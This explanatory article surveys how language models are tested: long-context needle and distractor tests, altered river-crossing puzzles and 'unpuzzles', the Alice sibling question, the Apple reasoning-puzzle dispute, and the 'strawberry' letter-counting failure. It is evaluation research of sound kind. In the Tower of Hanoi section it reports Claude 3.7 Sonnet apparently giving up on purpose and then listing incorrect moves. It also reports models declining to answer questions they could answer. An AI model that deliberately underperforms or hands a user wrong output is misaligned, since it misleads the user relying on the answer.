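Chroma published a study in July 2025 covering 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages to keep a model's input short, and customers need that less if models can read everything. But Chroma published its code, and RULER and NoLiMa, which came from other groups, show the same kind of decline as inputs get longer.

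Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured how close in meaning each was to its question, rather than just keeping or removing the matching words. It then tested every combination at eight text lengths and 11 needle positions. On short texts, the stronger models could answer even with the least similar needles. As the text grew, their scores fell faster for these needles than for the similar ones. Since the needle and question stayed the same, the extra text must have caused the decline. Unlike Kamradt, Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position.

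Another experiment added distractors, sentences that almost answer the question. The needle gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, which was to write every week, and a distractor gave the best tip from a college professor, which was to write every day. One distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both count as failures in a needle score, although a confident wrong answer is much worse for someone checking a contract.

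The results were less clear on whether standing out makes a needle easier to find. In Graham's essays, models did better with needles about unrelated technical papers than with needles about writing, which fit the essays. But in a haystack of technical papers, models did almost equally well with both kinds. Chroma says two topics are too few to generalize from.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. Chroma has no explanation. The result fits poorly with the simple explanation that a needle is easy to find because it interrupts the essay's argument, since shuffled text has no argument to interrupt. RULER showed that competing sentences of the same form make a needle harder to find, but a change of subject may matter less than people assumed.

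The most realistic experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories. Models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning raised scores in both conditions, but a gap remained. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not contain the dates, although it did. As with Claude 2.1, the score alone can't show whether the model missed the dates or was too cautious to use them.

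### Long-context testing in late 2026

By September 2025, plain needle tests were too easy to separate the leading models. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) launched a Stanford leaderboard and looked for tasks that recent models had not mastered. They chose two question-answering tasks from RULER, two tasks from the ∞Bench benchmark, and OpenAI's MRCR. In MRCR, a long conversation contains many similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third.

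Anthropic's long-context results for Mythos 5, which it introduced in June 2026, include another such test, GraphWalks. The model gets a list of links between nodes with random-looking names. In one version, it has to trace the links outward from a given node, step by step. In an easier version, it only has to find the nodes that link directly to a given node. The score combines the share of correct nodes that the model lists with the share of its listed nodes that are correct.

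According to Agentpedia, which relays the figures from Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the tracing version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the easier version, which requires finding only direct links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, nearly 14 times the length at which GPT-4 Turbo's recall of a single sentence had started to decline in 2023. But its score at a million tokens was still 18 points lower when it had to follow a chain of links. Chroma points out that a longer input in GraphWalks also means a bigger graph, so the decline from 91.1 to 79.4 mixes the effect of length with the effect of a harder problem.

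Long-context tests are less prominent now than they were in 2024. None of the five headline tests in OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement is a long-context test. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5's long-context ability mainly in terms of long jobs, saying that the model stays focused over millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis has made a similar change. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the company's own long-context reasoning test, AA-LCR, as a legacy evaluation. None of the nine tests in the company's main index is a needle test. The closest is GDP.pdf, which makes up 5% of the index. In it, a model answers 100 work questions from long PDF documents and gets credit for an answer only if it meets every requirement. A medical long-context test is among the extra tests that don't count towards the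 index score.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) builds on the harder needle tests by putting NoLiMa's needles into texts of up to a million characters and requiring models to cite the needle as evidence. In one variant, a second needle contradicts common knowledge, which shows when a model is answering from memory instead of from the text. GPT-4 Turbo made the same kind of mistake when it recommended Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge.

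### What the plain needle test is still good for

The plain test is also still in use. EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, includes Kamradt's test with its coloured chart, in English and Chinese. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the usual defence, that the test is useful for measuring "basic context window functionality" but falls short of testing understanding.

This defence is good, because a failure on the test is much more informative than a pass. A model that cannot find a sentence with all of these aids has little chance of finding one in a contract or a novel. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr 7B, a small model, retrieved a single needle only 36% of the time at 32,000 tokens and often missed needles far from the end of the text. They suggest that the cause was its design, in which each token can draw directly only on a limited stretch of text before it. Zephyr is based on the first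 version of Mistral 7B, which had done badly on all three needles in Machlab and Battle's experiment.

Engineers use the test the same way when they change how a model stores what it has read. The software keeps intermediate results in memory for every token. These take up a lot of space when the text is long, so compression methods shrink or discard some of them. If a method discards what the model needs to recall the needle, the score drops. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) checked its method this way with texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Two papers from October 2026, *ChampionKV* and *DropKV*, still include the single-needle test alongside harder tasks.

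The 2025 compression paper also avoids most of the ambiguity in Kamradt's version. Its needle is an arbitrary "magic number" and the prompt includes the opening words of the answer, so a low score is much more likely to mean that the model has lost the information.

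## River-crossing puzzles with the difficulty removed, 2024 to 2026

Users discovered that they could get models to make mistakes by simplifying a famous river-crossing puzzle. In the original, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. Without the farmer present, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage.

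The farmer has to take the goat first, because the wolf and the cabbage are the only pair that can safely be left together. Whichever of those two he takes next can't be left with the goat on the far bank, so he has to bring the goat back. The shortest solution takes seven crossings.

The solution to the standard river-crossing puzzle is widely available online, so a model can memorize it. An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle edited so that the familiar answer is wrong or the difficulty is gone. It tests whether the model can do more than recall the solution.

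### The farmer with two chickens

In 2024 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked models how many crossings a farmer needs to get across a river with two chickens, using a boat that holds one person and two animals. The answer is one, because everyone fits in the boat and no animal eats another. Some models answered five, according to The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*.

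Five is a strange answer, because even taking the chickens one at a time would need only three crossings. The answer looks like a leftover from the original puzzle, in which the farmer has to carry an animal back and forth. In another example, GPT-4o planned nine crossings after the user told it that the farmer didn't need to cross the river at all.

The test spread easily because anyone can see that the answers are absurd. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, attributed such failures to a lack of common sense and an inability to plan. But the examples were screenshots of single runs, and The Decoder noted that models could sometimes solve the puzzle when the prompt gave different clues. People make this kind of slip too. The Decoder's explanation of the puzzle mentions a sheep, although the only animals in it are chickens.

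### When the cabbage eats the goat

Another variant keeps the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, but the wolf eats the cabbage and the cabbage eats the goat. The boat still holds the farmer and one of the three.

| Crossing | Original puzzle | Reversed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the goat over | Take the cabbage over |
| 2 | Return alone | Return alone |
| 3 | Take the wolf over | Take the wolf over |
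| 4 | Bring the goat back | Bring the cabbage back |
| 5 | Take the cabbage over | Take the goat over |
| 6 | Return alone | Return alone |
| 7 | Take the goat over | Take the cabbage over |

In the reversed puzzle, the cabbage has to go first because the wolf and the goat are the only pair that can safely be left together. A model that recites the original answer fails on the first crossing, because it takes the goat and leaves the wolf with the cabbage. The correct solution is the original one with "goat" and "cabbage" swapped, so the reversed puzzle is exactly as hard as the original for anyone who follows the stated rules.

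### Reciting, guessing or failing to plan

The usual explanation for these mistakes is that the familiar words lead the model to recite a solution it has memorized. A more charitable one is that the model assumes the user has misquoted a known puzzle. Someone who types that the cabbage eats the goat may well have swapped the two by mistake, and answering the intended question would then be helpful. The model may also be bad at planning, in which case it would do no better on an equally simple but unfamiliar puzzle.

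The charitable explanation, that the model treats the prompt as a misremembered version of the classic puzzle, is hard to believe for the chickens. Someone trying to recall the wolf, the goat and the cabbage is unlikely to come up with two chickens and a boat that holds them both. A model that treats the prompt as a mistake should also point that out in its answer.

A tester can check for weak planning by keeping the logic and changing the story, for example by replacing the farmer with a courier and the animals with parcels. A model that can't plan should still fail. A model that was reciting a memorized solution or correcting the user should now get it right, because there is no famous puzzle to recite or misquote. Telling the model that the strange wording is deliberate would then help separate these two explanations, since it removes the reason to correct the user but not the memorized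 solution.

Fair Observer's *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025) describes a test that suggests recitation. The test added a bucket of meat to a version with a tiger, a goat and hay. The tiger eats the meat, but hay and meat protect each other when together. In 12 of 13 sessions, GPT-4o used the same nine-step plan, in which the farmer takes the goat over, then the tiger, and brings the goat back, as in the original puzzle. GPT-4o failed in ten of those 12 sessions and in the remaining one.

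The article's comparison of these nine steps with a four-step human solution is unfair, because GPT-4o's steps are single crossings and most of the human steps are round trips. The human solution takes seven crossings, so GPT-4o's plan was only two too long. Its writers also work with a company that has a logic engine to promote. Still, the unnecessary swap of goat and tiger is good evidence that GPT-4o started from the old solution.

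Another version removed the rule that hay and meat protect each other. This makes the puzzle impossible, because every first crossing leaves something to be eaten. GPT-4o kept offering solutions and never identified the puzzle as impossible.

These versions have an extra item and more rules, so weak planning could also explain some of the failures. The same is true of the experiments in *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025), which used variations of a related puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. In one variation, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. GPT-4 solved three of the variations and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved seven, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Ultra solved none.

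### Ninety-seven puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of these explanations in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and turned each into what they call an "unpuzzle" by editing it as little as possible to make the answer obvious.

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by zero or three. For only one colour to remain, the numbers of the other two would both have to reach zero, so the difference between them would have to be a multiple of three at the start, but the starting differences are two, two and four.

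The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon. When given this version, o1 went through an argument like the one above and correctly concluded that the answer was yes, because the argument no longer ruled anything out. It did not use the simpler solution of pairing up the chameleons.

To distinguish errors caused by memorized answers from errors caused by inability, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a different story but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. People graded the full set, and the last two columns cover only the 64 unpuzzles that had rewritten versions.

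| Model | Originals (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | Same logic, new story (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did worse on the 97 unpuzzles than on the much harder originals. All nine models tested on the smaller set did better once the story had changed. The gains for single models are often small (o3's five points are about three questions), but since every model improved, the familiar wording very probably causes some of the mistakes. However, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the rewritten versions, which the researchers then checked and sometimes edited, and these versions may simply be clearer.

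Familiar wording doesn't fully explain the failures, because o1 still failed 41% of the questions with a new story. Some of those new-story questions may be flawed, but o3 answered 80% of the set correctly, so flaws can account for at most about half of o1's failures on it. The rest seem to reflect real difficulty with easy problems.

The researchers also found material from the original puzzle in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers on the full set, and 22 of those were almost exactly the original solution. Models sometimes gave that solution without acknowledging that the question was different. This makes it more likely that they were reciting the solution than correcting what they took to be the user's mistake, but the experiment can't fully separate the two. The chameleon unpuzzle, for example, differs from the original by only two characters, so the change looks like a typing mistake.

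### Alice's brothers and sisters

A model can also fail an easy question that isn't based on a famous puzzle. In May 2024, researchers released a question called "Alice in Wonderland", which states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so if she has four brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters.

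Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked this question with four pairs of numbers. They ran every combination of model, numbers and prompt at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other conventional models tested scored below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

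GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, although the question was otherwise identical. The averages don't show this difference. Someone who tried only one version would have concluded that GPT-4 either had mastered the problem or couldn't do it at all.

Control questions about the same family ruled out some simple causes. One asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question and requires the same addition. Others asked how many siblings Alice had and how many brothers her sister had. The models did well on all of these, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. But they did not reliably count her as one of her brother's sisters.

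The question also shows how quickly a public test can lose its value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the question and answered almost all versions correctly, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a similar problem involving both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected contamination, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on examples of the original question to see whether this could produce the same pattern. Its score went from almost zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still failed the problem with both Alice and Bob. This makes it plausible, though not proven, that Anthropic's training data contained the question.

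Reasoning models did better, but many were still inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 got 97.3% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems, but only 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the friends version and two harder ones, and their results varied much less when the numbers in the problems changed. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that all their problems are similar, so the percentages are only weak evidence about reasoning in general.

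### Apple's actors and agents

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, including river crossing, and made each one larger until the models failed. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called the study a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose failings in language models.

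In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, because the agents fear rivals will poach their clients. The puzzle is a version of an old one about jealous husbands, with the characters changed. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more.

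The models mostly failed with three or more pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move by about the fourth. Yet the same model almost always solved a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models collapse beyond a certain complexity and may be facing fundamental barriers.

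The best-known reply to Apple's study was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It objected that some of the river crossings had no solution, and that Apple had counted models as failing when a complete answer would have been too long to write. Lawsen later said the reply was a joke and full of errors, The Decoder reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had championed Apple's study, dismissed the reply on these grounds, calling it an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct.

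### Why six pairs cannot cross

With six pairs and a boat for three, the boat can't carry all the agents at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks. While there are, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, because there are rival agents on either side. Each bank then holds only complete pairs.

The crossing that first splits up the agents takes at most three of them, so at least three pairs remain on the starting bank. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all the agents who crossed return, the agents are together again. Otherwise one complete pair has to return, since breaking up a pair is forbidden and two pairs don't fit. This leaves at least four pairs on the starting bank.

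Sending one pair over again achieves nothing. The only other option is to take all the remaining agents across together, but at least four remain and the boat holds three. So six or more pairs can never cross.

With five pairs, the same steps leave two pairs on the starting bank and then three, and three agents just fit in the boat. The same argument gives a limit of three pairs for a boat that holds two. This agrees with the rule that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier mathematical work.

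Apple had therefore marked models wrong on puzzles that had no solution. Lawsen went further and wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognizing this, but gave no example of a model doing so. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They explained that a boat for four would change the structure of the puzzle, but did not plainly say that the dropped cases had been impossible. They also noted that the models already failed at three pairs, which is a good defence because that case has a solution.

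Three pairs is also the largest number that can cross in a boat for two, so the puzzle leaves very little room for error. It is still small enough for a simple program to check every arrangement instantly. By the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), six people and a boat can be divided between two banks in only 128 ways, and many of those break the rules.

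Apple's researchers suggested that models had seen few examples with more than two pairs. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, doubted this, because solutions for three pairs are easy to find online under the puzzle's traditional names. Chan also noticed that models seemed to do much better when the puzzle featured jealous husbands or missionaries and cannibals. Sometimes their final answer was right although their written reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that they had memorized it. Chan gives no figures for these observations, but if they are right, Apple's unfamiliar characters kept the models from recalling a correct solution, whereas the familiar farmer in Gowers's puzzle had led them to recall a wrong one.

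### Were the answers too long?

The objection about length concerns the Tower of Hanoi. A tower of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write. A list of moves for 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, but Apple had allowed 64,000, so failing to write the list does not measure reasoning. In a few trials, several models wrote a short program that solved the 15-disk puzzle.

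The models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves or roughly 2,500 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake usually came within about the first 50 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write only a few moves at a time, and it still failed from about eight disks. The limit on output therefore explains the failures on the largest towers but not on the smaller ones. It also can't explain the river-crossing failures at three pairs, because 11 crossings fit in a few lines.

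Some models may have given up on purpose. When Chan repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then listed incorrect moves. This suggests it knew how to solve the puzzle, but a user who needed the list would still have received a wrong one.

### Larger is not always harder

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the river crossings with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only cases that have a solution and running each ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat that holds three.

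A boat for four removes nearly all the difficulty. Two pairs go over and one pair comes back, so the problem of whom to leave with whom, familiar from the classic farmer puzzle, never arises. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings, which requires patience and accurate bookkeeping but hardly any planning. Five pairs with a boat for three need only 11 crossings, but the only way through the middle is for three agents to go over, one pair to come back, and the other three agents to go over.

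Apple's assumption that more pairs make a harder puzzle was therefore wrong, even among the solvable cases. The researchers who re-ran the test overstate their result when they suggest that 100 pairs would challenge even human solvers. Both studies support a narrower conclusion, that the reasoning models of mid-2025 had trouble with small puzzles that allow very few correct moves. The re-run covered only one model, so it doesn't show whether others had the same weaknesses.

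### Altered puzzles in 2026

Models improved quickly on altered puzzles while these studies were under way. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o solved 19.6% of the 97 unpuzzles, and o3, released in April 2025, solved 74.2%. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer and would probably do better still. However, the unpuzzles have been public since July 2025 and the chicken puzzles since 2024, so contamination could partly explain a high score today. A better test would pair a newly altered puzzle with a version that has the same logic but a new story.

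The car wash question of February 2026 showed that models could still get simple questions wrong. Unlike an altered river-crossing puzzle, which states all its rules, it leaves the decisive fact unstated.

In April 2026 a user tried the reversed puzzle on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the model's full reasoning (sixhobbits, 2026, *kimi cabbage*). The user told Kimi to "listen carefully" before explaining that the wolf eats the cabbage and the cabbage eats the goat. Kimi restated the new rules correctly and concluded that the cabbage had to go first. It then considered taking the wolf over and bringing the cabbage back, which are the correct third and fourth crossings.

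At this point the farmer is on the starting bank with the goat and the cabbage, and only has to take the goat over. Kimi reasoned that the cabbage would eat the goat if the farmer left, and called the position a dead end, overlooking that the goat could go in the boat. After repeating this reasoning several times, it told the user that the puzzle was impossible. It added that the puzzle only works when one item can't be left with either of the others, which is true of the cabbage here.

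This was a single run, but in it Kimi understood the altered rules and failed to plan one crossing ahead. If it had been reciting the old solution or correcting the user, it would have taken the goat first.

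## Counting the r's in "strawberry", 2024 to 2026

In the best-known community test of 2024, users asked a model how many r's there are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but ChatGPT often answered two, and sometimes repeated that answer when users asked it to check.

### How the question spread

In August 2024, a post about ChatGPT counting the r's in "strawberry" went viral on the social network Mastodon. ChatGPT first answered two and wrote that it was sure. It then counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry" and added them to get three, but still answered that the whole word had only two. legoktm (2024) also got two as the first answer in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*

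TechCrunch and Inc. had written about it by the end of the month, according to Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). It drew more attention because the press was also reporting on an unreleased OpenAI project called Strawberry. Altman responded by showing off the strawberries in his garden.

OpenAI's Strawberry project was o1, its first reasoning model, released on 12 September 2024. Many people assumed that the project's name referred to the letter-counting question. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, denied this in a post quoted by Willison (2024), saying that the company had picked a random word and that the match was "a complete coincidence".

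OpenAI used the strawberry joke at the launch of o1-preview, the early version of o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a cipher in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For example, "oy" stands for t, because o is the 15th letter, y the 25th and t the 20th. The model had to infer this rule from one decoded example. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o did not solve the cipher and responded with a request for more rules. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), o1-preview took dozens of steps to decode the message "There are three R's in Strawberry".

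Decoding that sentence doesn't require counting. But Liang (2024) showed in *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* that o1-preview also answered the original question correctly.

The question takes seconds to ask and its answer is indisputable, so users began asking it whenever a new model came out. OpenAI released a voice model called GPT-Live-1 on 8 July 2026, and the next day a user posted a video of it getting the strawberry question wrong. *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) describes that video and another from launch day, in which a content creator called Husk asks how many e's are in "seventeen". Husk called this "the classic test".

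### What the model receives instead of letters

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into three tokens: "str", "aw" and "berry". According to Liang, the model receives these as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Nothing about the number 15717 shows that "berry" has two r's. To reach three, the model must have learned that the first token has one r, the second none and the third two, and must then add these counts.

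GPT-4o uses a different set of tokens. In the question "How many R's are in strawberry?", it receives "strawberry" and the space before it as a single token, number 101830. Without the space, the tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024).

Capitals and punctuation also change how "strawberry" is split into tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing the word, for which GPT-4 needs 22 different tokens. In capitals, for instance, it becomes "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". The model has to learn that all these sequences are the same word with the same spelling.

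A model can learn which letters are in a token without ever reading that "strawberry" has three r's. Its training data contains words spelled out letter by letter, typos, the same words in capitals, and code that cuts words into pieces. Each of these gives some evidence about a token's letters.

Models learn to spell quite well from such hints. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, correctly spelled 97.4% of 814 English words that it receives as single tokens.

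A model can count the r's in "strawberry" by writing the letters out first. If it answers straight away, it has to recall the spelling and count the r's while it calculates a single token, the "two" or "three" of its answer. If it first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", it only has to recall the letters one at a time, and each becomes a separate token in the text. It can then count the r's among those tokens.

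### Is tokenization the whole cause?

Most explanations attribute the mistake to tokenization. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether tokenization fully explains it. They asked nine models how often a letter appeared in each of 500 random English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other eight scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

Xu and Ma then separated the letters with dashes, spaces or commas in one experiment, and fed each letter to the model as its own token in another. Neither method reliably helped, and results were often worse. They concluded that tokenization does not cause the failures.

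That conclusion is too strong. Models rarely see ordinary words split up like this in training, so the unfamiliar input may have cancelled out any benefit. Uzan and Pinter (2025) make a similar objection in *CharBench*, adding that the inserted characters introduce noise and lengthen the input. The experiment does show that access to the letters isn't sufficient, because the models still often miscounted them.

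Rabe and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, with one model in each pair modified from the start. The modification added information about each token's spelling to the numbers that represent the token. In the largest pair, it raised the letter-counting score from 12.6% to 27.4%. On the strawberry question, the ordinary version answered two and the modified version answered three.

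The two models otherwise had the same training, so this is good evidence that hidden spelling causes some of the mistakes. But the better model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong. Both were also far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT, which have had much more text to learn spelling from.

#### Training data and architecture

Xu and Ma tested two other popular explanations. One is that models have seen too little text written as separate letters. To check this, they spelled out film reviews and other short texts letter by letter and asked the models whether each was positive or negative. The models were right more than 90% of the time with normal text and did slightly worse with the letters separated, but still far better than chance.

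This result shows that models can put letters together into words. The strawberry question requires taking a word apart, so the result doesn't rule out that models lack practice at that.

The other explanation is architectural. Yehudai and colleagues had argued mathematically that the size of a model's internal representations limits how well it can count, and that counting gets harder with more distinct letters. Xu and Ma compared words of the same length with different numbers of distinct letters and found no clear effect. But accuracy fell as words grew beyond about ten letters, the length of "strawberry".

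#### Repeated letters

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count how many times each letter appears in each of 10,000 words. The prompt included the correct counts for "strawberry" as a worked example. A model failed a word if it miscounted any letter. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, while most of the other models failed on more than half.

The researchers then compared the errors with properties of the words. In the table, 0 means no relationship with errors and 1 means a perfect one.

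| Property of the word | GPT-4o | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| How common it is | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last row is the number of letters minus the number of distinct letters, which is two for "strawberry" because r appears three times and no other letter repeats. Repetition was the best predictor of errors for every model. When a letter appeared two or three times, the models mostly undercounted it, so "two" is the typical wrong answer for "strawberry".

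The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, so they could roughly identify the letters it contained. The gap between spelling and counting was clearest in Gemma 2 9B, which could spell almost all of the common words in the 2025 spelling test but miscounted letters in well over half of Fu and colleagues' words. The gap is only approximate because the two tests used different words.

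Fu and colleagues also looked at letters that appear exactly twice in a word. The error rate was similar whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones, and they took this as evidence that tokenization isn't the main problem. But the model receives tokens rather than individual letters in either case, so the comparison only rules out adding up counts across tokens as the source of the mistakes.

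Uzan and Pinter used a much larger set of 175,000 words and other strings, and their results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. When seven models counted a letter, their errors were almost unrelated to the number of tokens. Tokens mattered more when the models had to say where a letter was, and GPT-4o did worse when the letter was in a longer token. GPT-4o answered 89% of the counting questions correctly, but only 63% of those asking for the position of a letter's last appearance. Part of that gap may come from the instruction to number positions from zero, which adds another possible source of error.

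Even for positions, the relationship with token length was modest, at about 0.25 on the same scale. Some letters also appear to be harder to count than others. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports that models were 6 to 12 points more accurate at counting rare letters such as z than common ones such as e.

#### Teaching GPT-4o to count

If a model has to learn how many r's each token contains, a developer can teach it. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 words, and it got 15.3% wrong. They then trained it further on the correct counts for 7,790 other words and repeated the test. They did the same for the letters a and m. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on the test words.

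| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 15.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Trained to count r | 0.7 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Trained to count a | 8.4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Trained to count m | 5.3 | 13.0 | 0.6 |

Conde and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned how many r's are in each token. That can't be the whole explanation, because practice with r also reduced the errors on m from 11.8% to 1.6%. More likely, the model already knew most of the spelling, and the training taught it to use that knowledge when asked for a count. It is unclear why this didn't carry over to the letter a.

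Xu and Ma had less success with Llama 3. Training raised its letter-counting score from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

Tokenization is therefore only part of the cause of the strawberry mistake. It forces a model to rely on memory for spelling that a person can see. Many models had memorized the spelling but miscounted a repeated letter when they had to count without writing anything down.

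### No habit of checking

Tokenization can't explain some of the viral answers. In a September 2024 example in Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came*, ChatGPT lists the letters of "strawberry" and correctly identifies r's in positions 3, 8 and 9, but gives the total as two. In the Mastodon post, it works out the correct total and then rejects it.

The model did not use the evidence it had just written to correct itself, possibly because it had already answered "two" earlier in the conversation. It generates text that fits what came before, and another "two" fits well.

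Xu and Ma's tests don't support the broader conclusion, which many people drew, that language models can't reason. GPT-4o got 86.3% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and 82.4% on letter counting. When they had it reason in steps before answering, its letter counting score came close to 100%. The model's knowledge of spelling hadn't changed, so its earlier errors came from answering without written steps.

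Xu and Ma also found that models with extra training in mathematics were no better at counting letters than general ones. Models trained for programming could write a short program that counted perfectly, but did so only when asked. Criticizing models for not recognizing when to use a reliable method is more useful than claiming they can't reason. Such models will still give wrong answers that the user may have no reason to suspect.

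A commenter on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* argued that people who ask about the r's in "strawberry" usually want help with spelling and are unsure whether "berry" has one r or two, in which case "two" would be the helpful answer. This plausibly explains the first reply, but not why the model kept answering "two" after the user had asked for separate counts of "straw" and "berry". It also doesn't explain why models miscounted letters in hundreds of random words.

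### Memorized answers and other words

By December 2024, GPT-4o could answer at least one form of the question. The linguist Mark Liberman, who writes for Language Log, asked it how many instances of the letter R there were in "strawberry" and got the right answer. A commenter found that the shorter "How many Rs are in strawberry?" still produced "two".

Liberman found that the model could also count letters in other single words, which suggests that it had done more than memorize one answer. But when it counted the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, it gave a total of 56 instead of 50. It went through the sentence word by word, left out some words, and miscounted the e's in ten others, and its own figures added up to 55. When Liberman asked again, it wrote a program and got the right answer.

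Another way to check for a memorized answer is to use a word with a different number of r's, such as "blueberry", which has two, or the misspelling "strawberrry", which has four. The misspelling works like an altered puzzle because it closely resembles the original but has a different answer. "Cranberry" is a poor substitute because it also has three r's, so a model that repeats a memorized "three" will pass.

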